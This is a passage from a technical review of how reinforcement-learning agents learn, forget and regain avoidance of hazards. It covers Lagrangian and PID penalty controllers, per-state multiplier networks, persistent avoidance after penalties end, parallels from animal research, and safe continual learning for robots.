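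The two versions reach different conclusions about where the early learning is stored. In the 2024 version, resetting the networks at the switch substantially hurt performance, while emptying the buffer made little difference. In the 2026 version, agents with reset networks were unstable at first but ended up performing about as well as the others. They still had the first stage's experience in the buffer, so they could have relearned the task from it. The two tests used different algorithms and mostly different tasks, and the later one had only two runs per setting.

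Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar schedule to collisions. Their agent searched simulated rooms for an object. It trained for a million episodes with no collision penalty, then for two million more with a penalty of 0.5 per collision. During the first stage, a separate network learned to predict collisions. The researchers then froze this network and gave its predictions to the agent.

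For one navigation model, the share of test episodes in which the agent found the object without hitting anything rose from 60.0% to 65.3%. The two-stage penalty by itself reached 63.3%, and a constant penalty reached 61.2%, but the constant penalty was only 0.1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of waiting. The agent kept its search skill, since it found the object in at least 65.3% of episodes.

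Freezing the predictor seems to have helped in new rooms. A version that kept updating it, without any collision penalty, did best in the training rooms but barely improved on the original model in new ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the predictor overfitted as collisions became rarer. The first stage had provided plenty of collisions to learn from, more than a cautious agent would have produced.

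On a real robot, the full method succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 4 for the two-stage penalty without predictions and 1 for a penalty from the start. The robot detected obstacles with a laser scanner instead of its camera, so these trials tested how it used warnings more than how well it had learned to recognise danger.

In *SEA-Nav* (2026), a collision becomes more likely to end the episode with a penalty as a four-legged robot gets better at reaching its goal. The algorithm then puts the robot back about two seconds before the crash to practise avoiding it. The robot therefore gets more of this practice as the penalty becomes more likely.

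The clearest example of forgetting in these robotics studies involves lifting a box. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) trained legged robots with arms to grasp, lift, carry and put down a load. After each episode, the algorithm raised the rewards for the stage the robot had reached and lowered those for the other stages.

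In a representative run with two robots, learning to lower the box made them forget how to lift it, and more episodes ended with the box grasped but still on the ground. The robots had to lift the box to earn the later rewards, so unlearning this skill wasn't rational. The algorithm responded by raising the lifting reward again, and the robots learned to do both. In simulation, the finished policy succeeded in 90.3% of trials with two robots. By contrast, *Mobile Robots through Task-Based Human Instructions using Incremental Curriculum Learning* (2024) found that continuing to reward skills from earlier stages only slightly sped up learning, probably because its robots had mastered each stage before moving on.

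Raising the reward worked for lifting because the robots had to lift the box in every episode, so the failure showed up at once and they could practise the skill again. A robot that stays away from a cliff gets no such practice from a higher penalty.

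## Penalties that fall when the agent behaves safely

A training algorithm can also adjust a penalty weight in response to how often the agent breaks the rules. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on harm instead of a price for it. At each step the environment returns a cost, kept separate from the reward, such as 1 whenever a robot touches a hazard. The agent then has to solve

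maximize expected return, subject to expected cost per episode ≤ d

A designer who can tolerate 25 hazard contacts per episode sets d to 25 and doesn't need to work out how much reward a contact is worth.

Lagrangian methods turn the limit back into a penalty, so that an ordinary algorithm can train the agent. The agent maximizes

return − λ × (cost − d)

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the Lagrange multiplier λ:

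λ ← max(0, λ + α(cost − d))

Here α is a step size. λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint and says λ can fall once the policy has become safely conservative.

### How good behaviour removes the penalty

Suppose the cost limit d is 25, the step size α is 0.05 and the penalty weight λ has reached 10. The agent has learned to keep well away from hazards, and its cost has fallen to 5. Each update now changes λ by 0.05 × (5 − 25) = −1. If the agent keeps behaving this well, λ reaches 0 after ten updates, and touching a hazard no longer carries any penalty.

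The agent can now get more reward by cutting through hazards. If its hazard contacts jump to 65 per episode, λ rises by 2 per update and takes five updates to return to 10. Until the agent changes its behavior, it exceeds the limit by 40 contacts in every episode.

Some of this is intended, because an agent with a cost of 5 is more careful than the designer asked and may be giving up reward as a result. In theory, λ should settle at a value where the best policy just meets the cost limit. An agent that takes more risks as λ falls is rationally unlearning its avoidance, and the only problem is that it often unlearns too much.

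How fast λ can fall depends on the cost limit, d. Cost cannot be negative, so λ can drop by at most α × d per update, which is 1.25 here. If d were 0, λ could never drop, and the penalty would stay in place after the agent had learned to avoid a catastrophe. But every accident, including those caused by random exploration, would raise λ permanently, and the agent might become too cautious to do its task.

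### Why cost and penalty oscillate

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes this update in control-theory terms as integral control, because λ is a running sum of past errors. λ grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit, when a high penalty is no longer needed. The cost then falls too far, and λ shrinks until the cost has climbed back to the limit, by which time λ is too low.

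A small calculation shows the cycle. Suppose each update changes the cost by 5 × (5 − λ), so the cost falls when λ is above 5 and rises when λ is below 5. The limit is 25 and α is 0.05. The last two columns add a proportional term, 0.1 × (cost − 25), which is explained below.

| Update | Cost, usual rule | λ, usual rule | Cost, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
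| 0 | 45 | 5.0 | 45 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 21 | 7.1 | 18 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 27 | 3.0 | 26 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 46 | 4.6 | 25 | 5.0 |

Under the usual rule, λ is highest at update 3, when the cost falls below the limit, and lowest at update 9, when the cost rises back above it. λ lags the cost by about a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, the same lag that Stooke and colleagues observed in a real training run. This imaginary agent still relapses, although it has no network or memories to lose and only follows the current penalty.

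### What the proportional and derivative terms add

Stooke and colleagues replaced the usual update with a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost)

The excess is the cost minus the limit, and each of the three K values sets the strength of one term. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the traditional method.

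The proportional term responds to the current excess before it accumulates. In the table, an excess of 20 adds 2 to λ, and this addition shrinks as the cost falls. The term also lowers λ when the agent is below its limit, so a PID penalty can fall faster after good behaviour than an ordinary penalty. This early fall helps keep the cost from swinging far below the limit and then back above it.

Stooke and colleagues also derive this effect mathematically. Let x stand for the policy's parameters, g for the excess, ∇g for the direction in which the excess grows fastest, and primes for rates of change during training. In a simplified continuous version, the traditional method gives

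x″ + A x′ + α g ∇g = 0

This is the equation of an oscillator in which A acts as friction. A proportional term of strength β changes the friction to A + β ∇g ∇gᵀ. The added friction is never negative in any direction, so it can only damp the motion or leave it unchanged.

The derivative term responds to rising cost even when the agent is below its limit, so it is the only one of the three terms that can oppose a relapse before the agent breaks the limit. Because Stooke and colleagues ignore falls in cost, this term can raise λ but never lower it. The integral term is still needed because, without it, λ would be zero whenever the cost was steady at exactly the limit, and no penalty would keep the cost there.

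They tested these controllers with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around hazards for 1,000 steps per episode. The traditional method produced oscillations or overshoots that settled slowly in most environments. In a button-pressing task for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a proportional term of strength 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. In a navigation task for the same robot, proportional terms of strength 0.25 and 1 reduced most oscillations to the noise level.

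Raising K_I also removed the oscillations but lowered the reward. At K_I = 0.1, λ swung between extremes from one update to the next, so the agent learned almost nothing about its task during some updates. A K_I of 0.001 with a proportional term kept λ fairly steady and the return high. Across four environments, with four runs per setting, adding the proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of K_I values. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task.

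Stooke and colleagues also estimate future reward and future cost separately, because the penalty weight λ may change quickly. Like the delivery robot that stored gain and risk separately, their agent does not have to relearn the cost of a hazard each time λ changes.

They also rescale the training signal so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal influence. Without this rescaling, if all rewards are multiplied by 10, λ must be ten times larger to have the same effect, and the agent can break the limit while λ is still too small. With it, training went almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. However, the scale stayed fixed within each run, so this is only indirect evidence about a reward that changes during training.

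### How well controllers work elsewhere

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian agents, even after considerable tuning. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with a constant λ on eight tasks, using ten runs per setting, and found that none of the three was consistently best.

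On a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, Spoor and colleagues' PID agents ended with an average cost of 27.5, compared with 9.1 for the usual update. On a box-pushing task with a limit of 25, the PID agents were the only ones to finish below the limit. The settings may partly explain the navigation result. Spoor and colleagues used a proportional strength of 0.0001, far below the 0.25 and 1 in the earlier experiments, and no derivative term. The two studies scale cost differently, so these strengths are hard to compare directly, but a controller that weak might respond too slowly.

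Letting the penalty fall when an agent behaves safely can lead to many more violations for little extra reward. On a task that rewards circling inside a boundary, with a cost limit of 25, agents with a constant λ earned a return of 45.2 at a cost of 4.8. The PID agents earned 46.1 at a cost of 23.4. They stayed within the limit, as instructed, but came close to it for only about 2% more reward. A designer who would prefer fewer violations even below the limit should set a lower limit or keep λ constant.

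*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tries a controller based on active disturbance rejection. The controller treats everything other than λ that affects the cost, including noise and policy changes, as one disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from recent changes in cost, and the controller adjusts λ to cancel it.

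The controller also moves its target gradually. If training starts at a steady cost of 85 and the limit is 25, the target starts at 85 and falls toward 25. At a rate of 0.1 per update, it reaches 69 after ten updates and 27 after fifty. This avoids a sudden surge in λ but, by design, allows violations early in training. With a constant target and suitable settings, the method reduces to a PID controller.

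The table gives the average percentage of training during which each agent violated its constraint. The algorithms are PPO and TRPO, which are on-policy, and DDPG and TD3, which are off-policy.

| Algorithm | Box pushing: usual / PID / disturbance rejection | Racing car: usual / PID / disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
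| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

The new controller did best in every comparison, but the gains were small for the off-policy agents on the racing-car task. PPO's results on that task varied by more than 20 percentage points, so the size of its improvement is uncertain. In half of the eight combinations of agent and task, the average cost over training was still above 25. The controller's moving target and observer both seem to help. In a separate PPO test, violations rose from 33% to 65% without the moving target and to 54% without the observer. The rate with PID was 79%.

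All these controllers still store the penalty as a single number for the whole environment. It reflects how much cost the agent has recently incurred, but not where the hazards are.

### A separate λ for each state

A limit on total cost also lets an agent be reckless in one place if it is careful elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) addressed this by limiting the expected future cost from every state. Each state then needs its own λ, so a neural network, called the multiplier network, takes a state as input and outputs its λ.

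Earlier multiplier networks oscillated badly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give two reasons why oscillation is worse when a network sets the multiplier λ than when λ is a single number. First, raising λ at a hazard can also raise it in safe states nearby, so the agent avoids places it could use. Second, when the policy changes, the network trains on different states and can suffer catastrophic forgetting, which erases penalties for places that are still dangerous.

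The second failure resembles what happened to Peng and Billard's constraint network after their robot stopped driving through the obstacle. Once the penalty weight λ is near zero at the hazard, training to maximize reward will teach even a policy that has forgotten nothing to stop avoiding the hazard.

Their method, ALaM, changes both the penalty and the way the network learns it. Write F for the amount by which the expected future cost from a state exceeds its limit. While the constraint is active, the penalty for that state is

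λF + (ρ/2)F²

where ρ is a penalty factor that grows while violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. The pressure to reduce F is the slope of this penalty, λ + ρF. Suppose λ is 2, ρ is 5 and F is 0.4. The effective penalty weight is then 2 + 5 × 0.4 = 4, without any wait for λ to rise. As F approaches zero, so does the extra pressure. This immediate response does much the same job as the proportional term in a PID controller. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also adds a quadratic penalty, after finding that oscillating updates made existing off-policy methods return repeatedly to policies with high reward and high risk.

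ALaM then calculates a target for each state's λ:

target = max(0, λ + ρF)

In the example, the target is 4, so λ now provides the weight that the quadratic term was providing. The network learns the targets by regression, taking several small steps to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the targets.

Earlier multiplier networks used gradient ascent, which raises the multiplier λ in states where the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it where the cost is below the limit. A state exactly at its limit contributes no gradient, so updates for neighbouring states can change its λ without being counteracted. With regression, the target for such a state is its current λ, so if updates for neighbouring states shift the network's output, the next steps can move it back.

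This advantage appears only after the first step. At the start of each round, the difference between target and output is ρF in every state where the target is above zero, so the first regression step moves in the same direction as gradient ascent. The later steps, which use the same fixed targets, have to correct the side effects. ALaM takes five steps per round.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues built ALaM on SAC and compared it with seven other methods on eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They tested it for 4 million steps, with five runs per task. ALaM had the best overall combination of high return and low cost. SAC agents with a single λ or an ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly, while PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered the final return. A version of ALaM that used gradient ascent instead of regression oscillated more and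 did worse on both reward and safety, which is good evidence that the regression helps.

### Does ALaM prevent forgetting?

The benchmark results show steadier training, but they are weaker evidence that the multiplier network remembers old hazards. Regression can preserve λ only for states in the training batches, which ALaM draws from an ordinary replay buffer. The buffer holds the most recent 2 million steps, so if the agent last approached a hazard at step 1.5 million of a 4-million-step run, the buffer contains no example of it during the final 500,000 steps. Unlike intrinsic fear, ALaM keeps no permanent list of dangerous states.

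The same fall after good behaviour can happen in a single state, because the rule for calculating targets can also lower valid penalties. Zhang, Yang and colleagues allow an expected cost of 0.1 per state, to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. With a limit of zero, the correct target would never be below the current λ, since expected future cost cannot be negative. But with the limit at 0.1, if the policy reliably escapes from a hazardous state, its expected cost there is 0 and F is −0.1. With ρ at 5, the target falls by 0.5 per round, so a λ of 2 would reach zero in four rounds.

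Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that λ converges and that the resulting policy is optimal, but the proof assumes exact function approximation. Under this assumption, each state's λ moves exactly to its target without affecting any other state's, as in a table, so forgetting cannot occur. The proof also requires expected return to be concave, and expected cost convex, in the policy. They acknowledge that the usual way of making reinforcement learning problems convex is hard to extend to a separate constraint for each state.

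One result suggests that the network can produce sensible penalties for unfamiliar states. Maps of λ around obstacles showed larger danger areas at higher speeds, when the agent needs more room to brake, even though it had rarely travelled at the highest speeds. The ordinary multiplier network's maps marked almost everywhere as dangerous at those speeds. But all these maps came from trained networks, and researchers would need maps of the same hazard from different points in training to detect forgetting.

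The tasks may not be a hard test of forgetting either. In the original Safety Gym, hazards appear in new random places each episode and often lie between the robot and its goal. An agent with a cost limit of 25 can also keep touching hazards without breaking its constraint, and each contact gives it new evidence of the cost.

Even a correct λ gives too little protection if the agent underestimates the cost that λ multiplies. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted costs with average costs over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimates, including in agents with PID control. One cause is choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. If two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the lower of the two averages 9.

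Gao and colleagues add a cost for states that resemble stored unsafe ones, which significantly reduced violations. However, the memory holds unsafe states collected by the previous iteration's policy. This keeps the memory relevant to current behaviour, but it may lose examples of hazards that the policy no longer visits.

### Telling oscillation from forgetting

A safe period followed by a burst of violations can have two causes. The penalty weight λ may have oscillated and fallen far enough to make the danger worthwhile, or the policy may have forgotten to avoid the danger even though avoidance would still earn more at the current λ. Plotting λ against cost helps distinguish them if λ stays high throughout, because a low penalty then can't explain the relapse. But the usual update lowers λ during any long safe period, so the two causes often coincide.

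A better test would hold λ constant. A researcher could save an agent during a safe period and make three copies. The first trains as usual. The second keeps learning, but with λ fixed at a level where avoidance is clearly worthwhile. The third has the same fixed λ and a learning rate of zero.

If only the first copy relapses, the changing penalty is the cause. If the second also relapses but the third does not, continued learning is damaging the agent's avoidance of danger. Relapses in the third would suggest that random action choice is the cause. Saunders and colleagues compared learning with not learning in Pong, where the penalty was constant, so an oscillating λ could not have caused the relapses they saw. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports violations after a change of task, and these also occurred without a slowly adapting λ.

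Spoor and colleagues' agents trained with a constant penalty weight λ come close to the second copy, but the published figures average cost over the last 5% of training, which would hide occasional relapses. Plotting the same data for each run over time could show whether these agents still go through safe and unsafe periods.

A multiplier network needs a further check, because it can forget while the policy does not. The researcher could choose a fixed set of hazardous states and measure the true expected cost from each in simulation at regular intervals. Applying ALaM's target rule to these true costs gives the λ that each state should have. If the network's output falls along with this value, the rule is lowering the penalty, and a stricter limit would help. If the output falls while the correct value stays high, the network has either forgotten the hazard or learned from a faulty cost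 estimate. Comparing the estimated and true costs would distinguish these two causes, and adding the hazardous states to every training batch would show whether missing data caused the drop.

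## When the penalty is removed and avoidance remains

An agent can keep avoiding something harmless after the penalty for it is removed. This is the opposite of most of the cases so far, in which agents stopped avoiding dangers that still mattered. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2027) studied this problem in small grid worlds by training an agent with an extra reward term and then removing the term.

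Prasad names the resulting behaviours after psychological disorders, such as anxiety and post-traumatic stress. These names are analogies, and Prasad acknowledges that no human or animal data yet supports them.

### Lava and a shock tile

The agent learns with PPO. It sees a 7-by-7 patch of squares and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Its value function also receives six numbers that Prasad calls appraisals, such as how close the goal is. One of them, the fraction of threats outside the agent's view, determines the threat penalty. At each step the agent loses

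penalty = weight × fraction of threats in view

In the environment that tests this penalty, a high-value goal lies behind a corridor lined with lava. Another goal at the same distance has an open path but is worth only 15% as much. Suppose the better goal is worth 1 and the agent walks ten steps with half the lava in view. At the highest weight, 0.3, the penalty adds up to 1.5, so the agent earns more by taking the smaller goal. Without the penalty, the better goal is worth 0.85 more if the agent avoids the lava, which remains deadly throughout.

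In a different environment, a tile on the short route to the goal shocks the agent, with a penalty of up to 0.4. The agent can also take a long, safe detour.

Prasad chose the main measure for each behaviour before running the experiments and scored every trained agent over 40 new episodes. Most settings had ten runs with different random seeds, but the threat penalty had 30. Without the penalty, agents chose the high-value goal 73% of the time. At penalty weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, this fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and 0%, although the agents still reached one goal or the other. Agents also avoided the shock tile, keeping an average distance of 5.8 from it at the strongest shock, compared with 2.2 for ordinary agents.

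The agents were responding to the threats, not just to being penalized. When Prasad repeated the test with penalties of the same size that no longer depended on whether threats were in view, avoidance fell from 100% to between 0% and 20%.

### What happened when the penalties stopped

Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further, with the added term either removed or kept. Each group had only five runs. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

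| Added term | What Prasad measured | Term kept | Term removed | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on a "drug" tile | Time on the tile | 0.68 ± 0.33 | 0.00 | Faded |
| Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.00 | Faded |
| Penalty when threats are out of view | Death rate | 0.53 ± 0.28 | 0.00 | Faded |
| Cost for each forward move | Share of moves that go forward | 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | Partly faded |
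| Penalty when threats are in view | Choice of the high-value goal | 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.39 | Mostly persisted |
| Shock tile on the short route | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.39 | Mostly persisted |
| Heavier discounting of later rewards | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.11 ± 0.22 | 0.00 | Persisted |

An agent that sits on the drug tile gets nothing there once the bonus ends, so it immediately has evidence of the change. An agent that takes the detour earns the same reward whether or not the tile on the short route still gives shocks. It could discover that the shocks have stopped only by taking the short route, which it has learned to avoid. Outdated rewards in a replay buffer can't explain why the avoidance persists, because PPO doesn't use a replay buffer.

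Prasad contrasts distorted rewards, whose effects fade, with habits that sustain themselves. Whether a behaviour lasts seems to depend on whether it brings the agent into contact with what has changed. Even a penalty's effect can fade completely, as it did with the penalty for having no threats in view, which drove agents towards lava. But an agent that had learned to stand still rarely found out that moving was no longer penalised. Agents that took the small, early reward never collected the larger one.

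The runs behind the average of 0.20 for the two avoidance behaviours probably differed sharply. One run that recovered fully and four that did not recover at all would give exactly 0.20 ± 0.39.

The threat-penalty result is also weaker than it looks. Agents with the same design that never received the penalty chose the high-value goal only 53% of the time, and many chose the smaller goal instead. If each run had a 53% chance of choosing the high-value goal, at most one of five runs would choose it about 15% of the time. The shock-tile result supports the same conclusion, but it also rests on five runs.

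### Making the agent take the short route

Prasad first tried rewarding agents for reaching the route they avoided, but they never went there to collect the reward. Prasad then penalized the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero during training, which worked. Prasad calls this a graded exposure curriculum, after a treatment in which patients enter a feared situation without their usual ways of protecting themselves.

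After the curriculum, Prasad tested the agents in the original environment, with no penalty on either route. They chose the high-value goal 93% of the time, averaged over 15 runs, and took the short route past the former shock tile 90% of the time, averaged over ten runs. These averages are consistent with full recovery in 14 of the 15 runs and nine of the ten. Even with so few runs, the difference from one in five is unlikely to be due to chance.

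The 93% is also well above the 53% for agents that had never received the threat penalty, so the curriculum seems to have done more than undo the penalty's effects. It probably also helped agents discover that the lava corridor was worth the risk, which is difficult even without the penalty.

This is good evidence that the agents could still learn to use the avoided route once something made them try it. But the curriculum changed their rewards as well as their experience, and Prasad does not say how long the further training lasted. A closer comparison would give both groups the same number of training steps and start some episodes partway along the avoided route, without penalizing the detour.

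These findings all come from a single-author study in small environments. Prasad also tested the threat penalty in a three-dimensional world, but ordinary agents there already avoided the threats completely, so the penalty could not improve avoidance. Prasad ran the removal and exposure experiments only in the grid worlds.

### Dogs that kept jumping

Psychologists found the same puzzle in animals decades earlier. In 1953, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne reported teaching dogs to jump over a barrier at a signal to avoid a strong electric shock. The experimenters then stopped the shocks. According to *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (Melzack, 1954), the dogs kept jumping for all 200 test trials, and most continued long after the bodily signs of fear had disappeared.

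This was a problem for the leading theory of the time, which held that animals avoid danger because doing so reduces their fear. The theory implied that a dog should stop jumping once it no longer feared the signal, as *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) explains.

Actor-critic models offer an explanation for why avoidance persists. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes a critic that learns to predict how good or bad each situation is, and an actor that learns which responses to choose. Suppose the critic values the signal at −1 because a shock usually follows, and jumping leads to safety, worth 0. The first successful jump turns out 1 better than predicted, so the actor becomes more likely to jump. After many jumps, the critic's value for the signal also rises to 0. Jumping is then no better or worse than predicted, so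 nothing teaches the actor to stop, even though the critic no longer rates the signal as bad.

Avoidance in animals can eventually fade. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes rodents that could jump to safety only once the shocks had stopped. They jumped faster and faster for about 20 trials and kept avoiding for many more, but after 270 trials they were staying past the time when the shock used to come.

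Moutoussis and colleagues explain both stages with a model that divides the wait before the shock into a series of states. An animal that jumps in the first state rarely experiences the later ones, so their bad values barely change. When it occasionally jumps a little late and gets no shock, the state it waited in becomes slightly less bad. The animal then waits there more often, and the delay slowly grows. When jumping was made impossible for a while in the simulation, the simulated animal learned much faster that the shock had gone. The bad values only had to fall far enough for the animal to start waiting and learn the rest from its own experience.

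Experiments with rats partly support this. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats that had learned to avoid shocks later heard the warning signal without shocks. They lost their fear about as well as rats that had received unavoidable shocks, so avoidance had not damaged their ability to learn that the signal was safe. But *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* found that rats with 20 days of avoidance training lost their fear more slowly than rats with eight when a barrier blocked their way to safety and no shocks came. The rats with 20 days of training also kept avoiding afterwards.

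Avoidance can return even after an animal has had evidence that the penalty is gone, so missing evidence does not fully explain why avoidance persists. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes an anxious strain of rats that avoided less by the end of a session without shocks but avoided again on the first trial of the next session.

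There are other reasons to be careful when comparing animals with software. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) found that mice persistently avoided a simulated predator after one bad encounter, while reinforcement learning agents usually needed several. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reports that when experimenters punished animals' avoidance response with the same kind of shock that had created it, the response at first grew stronger, whereas Prasad's agents gave up the safe route when it carried a penalty.

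### Why did these agents not forget?

These results seem to conflict with those from the deep Q-networks that kept walking off a cliff and the Pong agent that kept trying to enter a forbidden zone. If successful avoidance removes the evidence of danger, Prasad's agents should also have lost their avoidance, and losing it would have helped them.

Prasad's comparison group tests for forgetting, because those agents kept training with the penalty in place. None of them visibly went back to the short route or the high-value goal, but the test could have missed rare lapses. At the Pong agent's rate of about one attempt every 80 episodes, the agents would lapse only two or three times in the 200 episodes for each behaviour (five runs of 40), and avoidance would still be about 99%. Prasad would count such agents as avoiding the danger, but Saunders and colleagues would count them as relapsing.

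The effect of a lapse also depends on whether the danger is still there. If it is, the agent gets a penalty and becomes more cautious, but otherwise it gets a better reward and is more likely to take the same route again. A few complete lapses might therefore have been enough for Prasad's agents to recover after the penalty stopped. Most of them did not recover, so complete lapses were probably rare or the extra training was too short.

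The length of training is an obvious possible explanation, since the rodents' avoidance looked permanent after 100 trials but not after 270. No experiment described here varied how long a reinforcement learning agent trained after a penalty was removed. Prasad's agents did acquire avoidance quickly, since 150,000 steps with the penalty, a quarter of the usual training, produced nearly the full effect in ordinary trained agents.

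Exploration has better support, because the exposure curriculum worked by making agents try the other route. Random actions probably did much less, since it may take a long series of them to discover that a route is safe and worth taking. In Pong, a single movement could take the paddle into the forbidden zone, but Prasad's agents had to complete a whole route before they received the better reward. If this took six unlikely moves in a row, each with a probability of 5%, an agent would manage it by chance about once in 64 million attempts.

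Shared weights could also matter. Neighbouring positions on the hill are almost the same input, whereas a corridor of lava looks different from an open path, so training on the path may leave the agent's response to the corridor mostly intact. This is an inference, since Prasad did not measure how much training on one route changed the agent's preferences on the other. An experimenter could test it by making the two routes look increasingly alike and checking whether avoidance faded sooner.

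Rewards the agent still collects may also push it towards the danger, as the upward slope did on the hill. In Prasad's environments, the main reward comes at the goal, so the agent learns little about the short route from repeated trips along the detour. A large reward has no such effect if the agent never visits the place where it is. Most agents still did not return to the avoided goal after the threat penalty ended, even though it was worth more than six times as much as the safe one.

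Animal studies support the idea that a rewarding alternative helps avoidance last. Solomon describes an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer in which animals learned one route to food and were then punished for using it. Once they had stopped, the experimenters gave them a different rewarded route, and they never used the old one again. In many experiments where punishment worked only temporarily, the animals had no other way to get food. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* suggests that people may find it especially hard to give up avoidance that takes almost no effort, such as clicking a button. None of these studies shows that the same factor explains why Prasad's agents kept avoiding danger when others forgot to.

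To test whether removing the shock makes avoidance fade, researchers could train one agent to avoid the shock tile, then make two copies and remove the shock for only one. They could train both for much longer and record every visit to the tile. If visits began at a similar rate in both, the agents would be losing avoidance in the same way, and only the results of those visits would differ. Repeating the test with similar-looking routes, more random actions or small rewards along the short route would show which of these makes avoidance fade.

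### Removing a danger from memory

An agent that never forgets a danger will keep avoiding it after the danger is gone. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) presents an extreme case, an algorithm called A-learning. Whenever an action leads to an unpleasant signal, the algorithm flags that action for the features the agent observed. It also flags actions that lead to states where every available action is already flagged. The algorithm never removes a flag, which guarantees that the agent's policy eventually stops changing, but also means that the agent will keep avoiding a broken bridge after someone repairs it.

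Intrinsic fear has a milder form of the same problem. If the bridge were repaired, the old examples would stay in the danger list, and the fear model would discourage the agent from making the safe crossings that could provide evidence that the bridge is now safe. Designers who remove a danger should therefore also delete or relabel its stored examples and retrain any network that learned from them.

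Sanchez and colleagues relied on ordinary reward to outweigh any outdated fear in their agent's frozen memory. Prasad's results suggest that this may not happen if an agent gets the reward only after completing the feared route.

An exposure curriculum can overcome the remaining avoidance, but if the danger is still there, it would also push the agent towards it. Designers should first check that the route is safe by sending a separate test agent along it in simulation or inspecting the real site. If several hazards look alike, designers should also test the retrained agent at the ones that remain, because learning that a repaired bridge is safe may make it less careful at one that is still broken.

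## A robot arm and a coffee mug: safety when the task changes

A safety rule can stay the same when a robot's task changes. A robot arm that has learned to turn off a faucet without knocking over a coffee mug may next have to push a button with the same mug in the way. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) studied how such changes affect learned caution, using two simulated robots with speed limits. The group's larger follow-up, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, added the arm and the mug and compared eight training methods.

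### Missing legs and a mug in the way

The first robot is a simulated cheetah with one front leg and one back leg. It earns reward for running forward, minus a small penalty for effort, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends above 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, the experimenters remove a leg or put it back. Over eight stages, the cheetah is intact four times, without its back leg twice and without its front leg twice. A four-legged "ant" goes through the same sequence with a limit of 2.6 metres per second, losing both front legs or both back legs. Coursey and colleagues chose such drastic damage because when they changed only a robot's mass or friction, a single policy could handle every version, so the agent had no need to remember several.

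The arm trains on three tasks in turn, closing a faucet, pushing a button and closing a drawer, for 2 million steps each, and then repeats all three. The mug stands at a random position between the arm and its goal, and the agent can observe that position. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, which is 90 when the mug lies flat. Episodes last 500 steps and continue after the mug falls, so knocking it over at the start can bring the episode's total cost to about 45,000.

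The robots with speed limits face a conflict because running faster earns more reward but eventually breaks the limit. A cheetah robot that runs badly therefore stays under the limit without having learned to. The arm, however, can in principle do its task without touching the mug.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to protect what a network has learned on one task while it learns another. When the first task ends, the algorithm saves the network's weights and estimates how important each one is. During the second task, it minimizes

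loss on the new task + Σ (k/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

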